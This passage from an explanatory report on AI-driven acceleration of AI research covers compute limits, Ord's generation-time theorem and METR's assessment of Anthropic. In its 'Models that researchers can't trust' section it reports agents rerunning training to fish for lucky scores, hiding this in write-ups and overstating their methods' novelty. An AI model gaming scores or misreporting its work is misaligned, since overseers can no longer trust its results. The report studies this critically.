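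If each experiment has to use, say, 1% of the computing of a full training run, the company can still run only 100 experiments with the computing of one full run. If its supply of chips is fixed, that computing doesn't grow, so efficiency gains improve the models without letting the company run more experiments.

Supporters of the software-only explosion, including Davidson, reply that researchers already learn a lot from small experiments, and that better researchers would waste fewer of them. There seems to be a lot of computing to save. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, choosing experiments better so that two in ten do would help as much as doubling the number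 of chips. Aschenbrenner adds in *Situational Awareness* that tireless researchers could check each experiment so carefully that hardly any would fail because of a bug.

AI also seems to be getting better at making decisions about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview's decisions were better than human researchers' 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

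These savings are real but limited. A team whose experiments succeed one time in ten can gain at most a factor of ten by choosing them perfectly. The real limit is probably lower, because some failures are informative and nobody can tell in advance which surprising idea will work. A tenfold gain within a year would still be enormous. Better choices could start an intelligence explosion that a shortage of chips later slowed down. For the explosion to continue indefinitely, small experiments would have to keep predicting how large models behave.

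### Algorithms that work only at scale

Some evidence counts against relying on small experiments. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the kind of network that language researchers commonly used before it. According to Forethought's summary in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching to the transformer in training runs of about 10^15 operations was equivalent to having roughly six times as much computing power. The gain was 28 times at 10^17 operations and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale of the original 2017 transformer.

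This creates two problems for a software-only explosion. If many good ideas look mediocre in small models, researchers restricted to small experiments will discard some of them. And if some past software progress came from ideas that worked because training runs kept growing, software would improve more slowly once the runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that pretraining methods have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

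Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is the computing used for training. Better software raises A, which helps only while A is smaller than T. After that, even a large number of excellent researchers can't increase capability further without more chips.

The first problem seems manageable, judging by the transformer's figures. The transformer's advantage grew nearly fivefold between 10^15 and 10^17 operations, and both runs are tiny by current standards. A researcher could have tested several small sizes, seen the trend and extrapolated it without doing a large run. This works for ideas with a smooth trend. An idea that makes small models worse and helps only very large ones would be much easier to miss.

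On the second problem, Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms weaken the case but thinks the effect is small. Someone who compares the methods of 2019 and 2026 on a 2026-sized run credits software with gains that came from seven years of growth in the size of runs. A company that measures its progress every few months, at its current scale, makes a much smaller error because the scale has hardly changed since the last measurement. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish the data so that others can check. Outsiders' estimates, including some of those behind the threshold calculations above, often span several years, so they may contain more of this error than the companies' own figures.

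### What Anthropic has disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from better algorithms. He reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so most of these far better models used less than five times as much computing.

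*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure covers most, but not all, of the year's models, and a commenter there suspects that the largest, Mythos and Fable, used more.

This is good evidence that AI can improve a great deal without much larger training runs, and it makes the extreme version of the scale problem look unlikely. It also means that estimates of software progress based on outsiders' guesses are probably too low for Anthropic, because if its models needed less computing than people thought, its algorithms must have improved more.

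It doesn't settle the dispute with Erdil, because the operations that go into a finished model don't include the experiments that showed Anthropic how to train it. A company could halve the computing power its training runs need while using ten times as many chips for the experiments that made this possible. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both of his statements are consistent with progress coming from better algorithms that researchers find through experiments.

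AI companies could find out how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. AI agents would make this cheaper, since a company can assign a team a hundred extra agents for a month without hiring anyone. Asking research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both would be cheaper still. If doubling the researchers alone brought nearly as much progress as doubling both, a fixed stock of chips would slow automated research only slightly.

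## How does the length of each improvement cycle limit growth?

The growth equation in the previous section assumes that every gain in software immediately helps with the next one. In practice, a better system can't do any research until someone has trained it, which can take months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows that if the generation time, the length of one full round of improvement, can't fall below some minimum, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it can't become infinite by any date.

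Ord compares the loop to the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that they are hard to hear, and a smooth curve describes the howl well enough. In AI research, a step can last months or years, so a smooth curve can be badly wrong.

### Why the rounds have to get shorter

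If each round of improvement takes at least three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite. The same is true if the minimum is one second.

Ord's theorem also covers rounds that vary in length. Capability becomes infinite by some fixed date if and only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.

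Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit. The first 83 rounds take five years, and the first 12,400 or so take ten. If the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years.

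If every improvement cycle takes the same amount of time, capability stays finite after any number of cycles, however steeply the gains rise. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each three-month cycle adds the square of the current level. Capability grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and after fifteen months it is above 3.2 million. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would reach infinity after three months, because each gain would start contributing at once instead of at the end of the cycle.

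In that example, capability doubles about every eight days on average during the fifth round, and the doubling time keeps falling towards zero even though the generation time stays at three months. A company that tracked only its doubling time might therefore wrongly think it was approaching a mathematical singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

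### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described one way improvement cycles could get shorter. If AI did all the research behind the regular doublings in computing speed, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed could become infinite in a finite time without growing exponentially from one generation of machines to the next. It would be enough for the tenth generation to be 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth 10,000 times as fast, but 10 times and 100 times as fast would be too little.

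Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings finish at 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, as before. The fifth should take six weeks but takes three months, so the total is 32-fold at year 4. From then on, four doublings fit into every year. Speed grows 16-fold a year and reaches 512 times its starting level at year 5. Other minimum lengths give very different results:

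| Shortest possible round | Total at year 4 | Total at year 5 | When it passes a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | – | two minutes before year 4 |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | year 5.1 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | year 7.75 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | year 21 |

Any minimum cycle length prevents growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but in practice the length of that minimum matters much more than whether there is one. A one-month minimum delays the millionfold gain by little more than a year, while a one-year minimum delays it by 17 years.

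### How long real rounds take

Of the three feedback loops, the software loop has the shortest delays and the chip-production loop the longest, according to Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*. Here are rough durations for some of the steps:

| Step | Typical length | Loop | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an agent's tools and instructions | seconds to hours | software | only computing |
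| Training run | one to several months | software | only computing |
| Safety evaluation | days to months | software, if it comes before internal use | mostly computing, plus people's time |
| New chip design | one to three years | chip design | making and testing samples |
| Chip plant | two to five years | chip production | construction and new machinery |
| Clinical or field trial | weeks to years | medicine, farming and other fields | patients, crops or machines |

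Training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach a natural limit of about nine months around 2027. A company planning a longer run would do better to start later with better algorithms and chips.

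This trend toward longer training runs is the opposite of what a singularity requires, but it is weak evidence about how short a run could be, because companies chose long runs to train larger models. Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, which suggests that shorter runs are already practical. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

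Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because training is a long series of adjustments, each starting from the result of the previous one. Trammell calls this serial depth. Extra chips allow more experiments at once, but beyond that point only better technology, such as faster chips, can make each experiment finish sooner.

Safety evaluations vary more in length. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, while outside testers have had only days or weeks with some later models. An evaluation before public release doesn't slow the improvement cycle if the new system is already doing research inside the company. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal use, or limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Requiring evaluation before internal use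 would lengthen every cycle, even if training became almost instantaneous.

A new chip typically takes one to three years to design, manufacture and test. Even if AI finished the design in an afternoon, a factory would still need months to make the first samples. Solomonoff's example was about computing speed, so the one-year row in the table above is probably the most realistic for it.

Chip plants take even longer to build. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, today's most advanced chip-printing technology, would take decades. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each further tenfold increase in an AI company's computing power adds about a year to the time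 needed to build it. If so, rounds in this loop are getting longer as the projects grow.

Clinical and field trials are part of the cycles through which AI would get better at medicine or farming, not of any cycle that improves AI itself. Large phase 3 drug trials commonly take one to four years, and a crop trial needs at least one growing season. If each new drug design depended on the results of the previous trial, a medical AI would complete only a few rounds in a decade, even if AI research completed one every day.

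At the other extreme, an agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions in seconds. Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same, because these tools are only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Chan and colleagues mention an option in between, in which a company repeatedly improves an existing model through further training instead of starting again. They say nobody knows how far this can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would slow AI research.

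### Would retraining stop an explosion?

Tom Davidson had already considered the objection about long training runs in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought. He concluded that retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally capable model with half the computation and in half the time, as long as it can still spread the work over enough chips.

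In Davidson's median estimate, software efficiency has to double five times before automated research runs twice as fast. If the company retrains, it needs a sixth doubling to halve the length of the training run as well, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The delay is much greater if full automation arrives suddenly, before training runs have become shorter. In one of Davidson's simulations, software efficiency at first doubles about once a month. It reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run takes 30 days, and in 16 months if it takes 100 days.

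These calculations allow the training run to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. Davidson's later forecast with Thomas Houlden can be used to estimate a lower limit. In that forecast, the best possible software is between 6 and 16 factors of ten better than the software at the start. If each halving of the run takes six doublings of efficiency, there is room for three to nine halvings, which would shrink a 100-day run to between ten days and five hours. This estimate is rough, and a company could devote more of its gains to speed, but it suggests that the shortest possible round could be far below three months and still well above zero.

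### How much can one round add?

Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI has fully automated the research, the first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months and each later one about 76% as long as the one before. Without other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If every doubling needed its own three-month training run, the time per doubling would reach that three-month minimum by the third doubling, and progress would level off at one and a half times its starting speed.

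But one run can deliver more than one doubling. During the run, the existing agents keep looking for improvements for the next one. If each generation of agents is larger or more capable than the last, it can find more improvements in the same three months.

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model this with the same estimates. In their equation, improvements reach the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that with any such delay, software quality never reaches infinity, which agrees with Ord. But with a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a tenfold gain becomes a hundredfold gain, then ten-thousandfold, then hundred-millionfold, within about 19 months.

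Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Their model leaves out shortages of chips and data, and their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional feedback channel that works instantly. Still, the proof shows that a minimum round length doesn't by itself limit growth to an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil expected something similar in a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec. He thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He preferred an equation in which the logarithm grows exponentially.

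Ord finds it quite plausible that each round would instead add a fixed percentage. In that case, as AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a very fast exponential, then levels off as AI approaches some limit on its capability.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much more a growing workforce can get done in a fixed three months. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Accurate simulators and better ways to coordinate agents would let more workers contribute usefully at once. If these tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower too, and in the worst case automation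 raises the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely begun to measure this.

### Too fast to follow, but finite

Two of Ord's examples show that a mathematical singularity has little to do with how fast capability grows. In the first, successive rounds of improvement take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after 25 months, a number with 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years and adding only 1/n to A. Here A does become infinite, but this takes about a century, and after ten years A is still below 12.

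Ord therefore warns against treating his result as reassuring. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before. Companies and governments would have much less time to notice problems and respond. The theorem is compatible with a singularity in the looser sense of a period of change too fast for people to follow.

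Slow physical steps can make fast AI research more dangerous. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each recipient. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both act as fast as AI allows. Chan and colleagues also accept that slow experiments, supply chains and regulation might prevent even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much, which would give society more time.

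### What the theorem leaves open

Ord sorts growth by what would happen if it continued forever, but real growth eventually stops. He hopes the distinction is still natural in the real world but says there is no guarantee. A company also can't use the theorem to tell which kind of growth it is in, because a few rounds of data are weak evidence of how later rounds will go. For example, if monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would grow about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite, even though the first few months might look like the start of a mathematical singularity.

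Even an infinite result may reflect only a small improvement. For example, if researchers measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake, that time becomes infinite when its reliability rises from, say, 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete has a similar weakness. An AI could score infinity by doing routine computer work perfectly and still lack creativity or the ability to learn a new job.

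## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Whether AI research can speed itself up depends partly on how much AI already contributes to it. The most detailed public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup came from AI.

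### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that some of the data covered unreleased models, which METR didn't ask to try.

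METR's best guess is that Anthropic's recent pace is about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. Most of the team agreed with this judgement.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

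The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic gains almost eleven extra months of progress a year, and at 1.4 times it gains less than five.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

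So far AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. According to METR, AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the core work of training models, but researchers saw "signs of life".

### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn from the details how to go faster.

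Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. That analysis is especially important for deciding whether physical limits slow AI research, and without it outsiders can't check how METR assessed, say, a shortage of chips for experiments. The finding also covers only one year, which is less time than it takes to build a chip plant, so a shortage that began in 2028 would be consistent with it.

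Anthropic's public statements have also been more cautious than its private ones. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

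The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In a document for investors, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

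### One bend in a graph

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the forum user nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the faster progress. He notes that scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor, but only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. The second might therefore be the same advance in reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic a year later.

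This would explain both the size and the timing of the change, and METR also thinks that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration by October 2026. More data on the same trend might not show which explanation is right. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, so both explanations would fit if Anthropic's pace merely stayed high. A further increase in pace would be better evidence that AI is responsible.

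The shape of the graph is also uncertain. Another forum user replotted METR's scores in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that they also fit a sudden jump with Mythos, a larger type of model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If that fit is right, part of the apparent acceleration came from a one-time increase in model size.

A few impressive milestones can give a misleading picture of acceleration. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Its examples are a model that managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, another that managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and a third that managed 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Both rates are faster than the old trend, but the examples on their own suggest that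 growth slowed in the second year.

### Code, surveys and computing bills

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the work, such as cleaning up old code, would never have been done without AI and may be worth less than the work people used to prioritize.

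METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much the extra code has raised researchers' overall productivity. He assumed that each line is worth as much as before 2025, and every model he tried then implied that researchers had become more than twice as productive. As a rough illustration, if coding and everything else count equally in research and the elasticity of substitution is one, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, output only doubles. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

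Surveys measure productivity more directly, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported in March came from a survey of 130 employees, and the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on a straightforward reading, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI help if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and when thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely.

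People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in the value of what they produce. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. By October, Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 12 times with their best internal model, but that figure comes from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

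Another measure is the share of research that Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This share could overstate the speedup if Claude leads many routine projects while people lead the few that matter most, or understate it if Claude does nearly all the work on projects that people lead.

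OpenAI tracks how much its researchers spend on agents. The highest figure is $23,000 a day for one researcher, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). That would be nearly $6 million over 250 working days, which suggests that OpenAI considers agents very useful. But a company with its own models may tolerate a lot of wasteful spending. Spending could also understate the growth in agents' use, because the same amount buys more work if agents get cheaper.

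Udinmwen also reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). An average over such different tasks is a poor measure of how much faster the whole process runs, because the tasks where agents fail may be the ones that limit its speed.

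In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). It can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of code and experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), also tracks OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index. The index is closer to what matters, because code and experiments help only if they lead to better models.

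### How much faster do researchers have to be?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires a much bigger speed-up for researchers. She works backwards in three steps.

The first step is to separate software from computing power. If growth in computing power stays the same and software used to provide half of all progress, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If software used to provide two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

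The second step separates researchers' labour from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is one. Under these assumptions, making software research two to three times as fast through labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping the new pace takes more and more work. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now need to be about ten times as productive. This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but both figures are very uncertain.

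The result depends heavily on the second step. The table shows how much faster overall progress would be if software used to provide half of it, leaving out the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| Researchers' productivity | Overall pace if labour has a weight of one half | If labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 1.6 |
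| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Cunningham and colleagues cited researchers' pay as one third of costs. If labour is weighted by that share, even a twelvefold gain would not double the pace of progress. So either labour matters more than its share of costs suggests, something else contributed to the acceleration, or the pace of progress hasn't doubled.

METR's finding also bears on how severely a shortage of chips limits research. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of one third, research can run at most 1.5 times as fast on the same chips, however many researchers a company has. If the pace has doubled mostly because of AI, software research must be running more than twice as fast, which is above that limit. If the true figure is only 1.3, software research needs to be about 1.5 times as fast, so the limit could still hold.

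Tom Davidson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because labour grew faster and the supply of computing power did not. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow research later, a version of the bottleneck claim he always found more plausible.

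### Agents working alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could make a real research advance without people. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a way of improving a model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. The target was the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the method.

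Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains from breaking the rules. Even that remaining gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Newer models with more recent training data did better but still could not match the original human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, which it had apparently memorised. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several experiments went badly. The models therefore had difficulty both finding new ideas and carrying out known ones well.

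This test was demanding because Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that people had already found to work. Most human researchers would probably also fail to produce a comparable method on demand with the same computing budget. A single method is too little to generalise from, but the test shows how far these models were from doing reliable research on their own.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in July 2026 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. Agents can therefore do much of the work on a project without producing research that experts would accept.

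AI models do much better when they have a clear score to improve. Anthropic repeatedly tests how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up by anything like 52 times.

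In another Anthropic experiment, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

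The evidence that Claude has good research judgement is weaker than it first appears. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases, but Anthropic had chosen those cases because the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged both comparisons.

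Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, because METR looked at a company where people choose the goals, reject bad ideas and use agents for the rest, while Epoch AI looked at agents working without people. A twofold speed-up with human help is therefore poor evidence that the loop could run without it.

### Does the acceleration compound?

Cotra expects AI to speed up its own development increasingly as it improves. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, and several forecasters shortened their timelines in response to it.

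How soon such an explosion could happen depends on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose that much progress would have taken n years at the old pace. Anthropic now works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes n/2 years. If each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example, the whole explosion takes n years. The minimum length of a training run would stretch out the later doublings.

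Anthropic's record isn't enough to estimate n, because it contains only one doubling, and part of that may have come from hiring or reinforcement learning. METR's main analysis also describes the recent scores with a single steeper trend since October 2025. Compounding progress should eventually make the scores curve upwards, but a year of noisy data is too little to show whether they do.

Nathan Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models have become central to building better models, but argues that friction will keep progress from speeding up indefinitely. Much of this friction comes from having to improve many things at once. Agents are good at raising a single score, but a leading model has to be good at many tasks. Lambert says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3% of performance,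 especially without making the model worse at something else.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from using more agents. A researcher can gain a lot by running three or four at once, but few people can think of useful tasks for 30 or 40 every day, let alone 300 or 400. Agents built on the same model also tend to have similar ideas. Companies can partly solve the shortage of tasks by letting agents manage other agents, as Anthropic already does, but Lambert thinks the AI managers will soon run out of useful tasks too.

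Lambert's remaining source of friction is money and politics. Small experiments cost less than a million dollars a day, but a leading company spends billions on research computing and is unlikely to give AI full control over it. People will therefore keep deciding which large projects go ahead. Lambert does not consider this a big obstacle, and it would shrink if managers came to trust the agents' recommendations.

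One doubling of the pace isn't enough to show whether Cotra or Lambert is right. If agents gave Anthropic a large one-time boost, its scores would keep rising steadily at the new rate, much as Lambert predicts. If the pace reached three or four times the old one without faster growth in computing power or staff, that would be strong evidence for compounding. It would also be hard to reconcile with Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

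### Models that researchers can't trust

Even very capable agents may slow research down if people can't trust them. In Epoch AI's test, both agents reran almost identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better. Owen and Bye found that both agents recognised that this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model with luckier scores) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out. Both also made their methods sound newer than they were. Epoch AI's researchers therefore had to check every result, which cancels some of the benefit of using agents.

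If researchers have to check the work of AI agents, and checking a project takes a tenth of the time they would need to do it themselves, then by Amdahl's law they can become at most ten times as productive, however fast the agents are. If checking takes half the time, they can become at most twice as productive. Anthropic has already run into this problem with code, because Claude writes it faster than people can review it.

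AI can do some of the checking. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. This saves people time, but Anthropic estimates that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. An AI reviewer closely related to the model that wrote the code might also share its blind spots or its tendency to cheat.

Untrustworthy models slow research only if people notice the problem and take the time to deal with it. Repeating an experiment exposes a false benchmark score, but a subtle fault in the training data might not show up until several models later. A company racing its competitors might also check less and accept more errors, which would make research faster but less reliable.

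Companies have a strong incentive to train models out of cheating that wastes their researchers' time. If they succeed, they remove this obstacle to faster research. If training only teaches the models to hide their cheating better, people will check the models' work less when it needs more checking. Anthropic thinks rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors.

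## How do agents perform on work that has no answer key?

Most paid work has no answer key, such as a list of correct solutions or a set of tests for a program to pass. A client decides, for example, whether a drawing is good enough to pay for.

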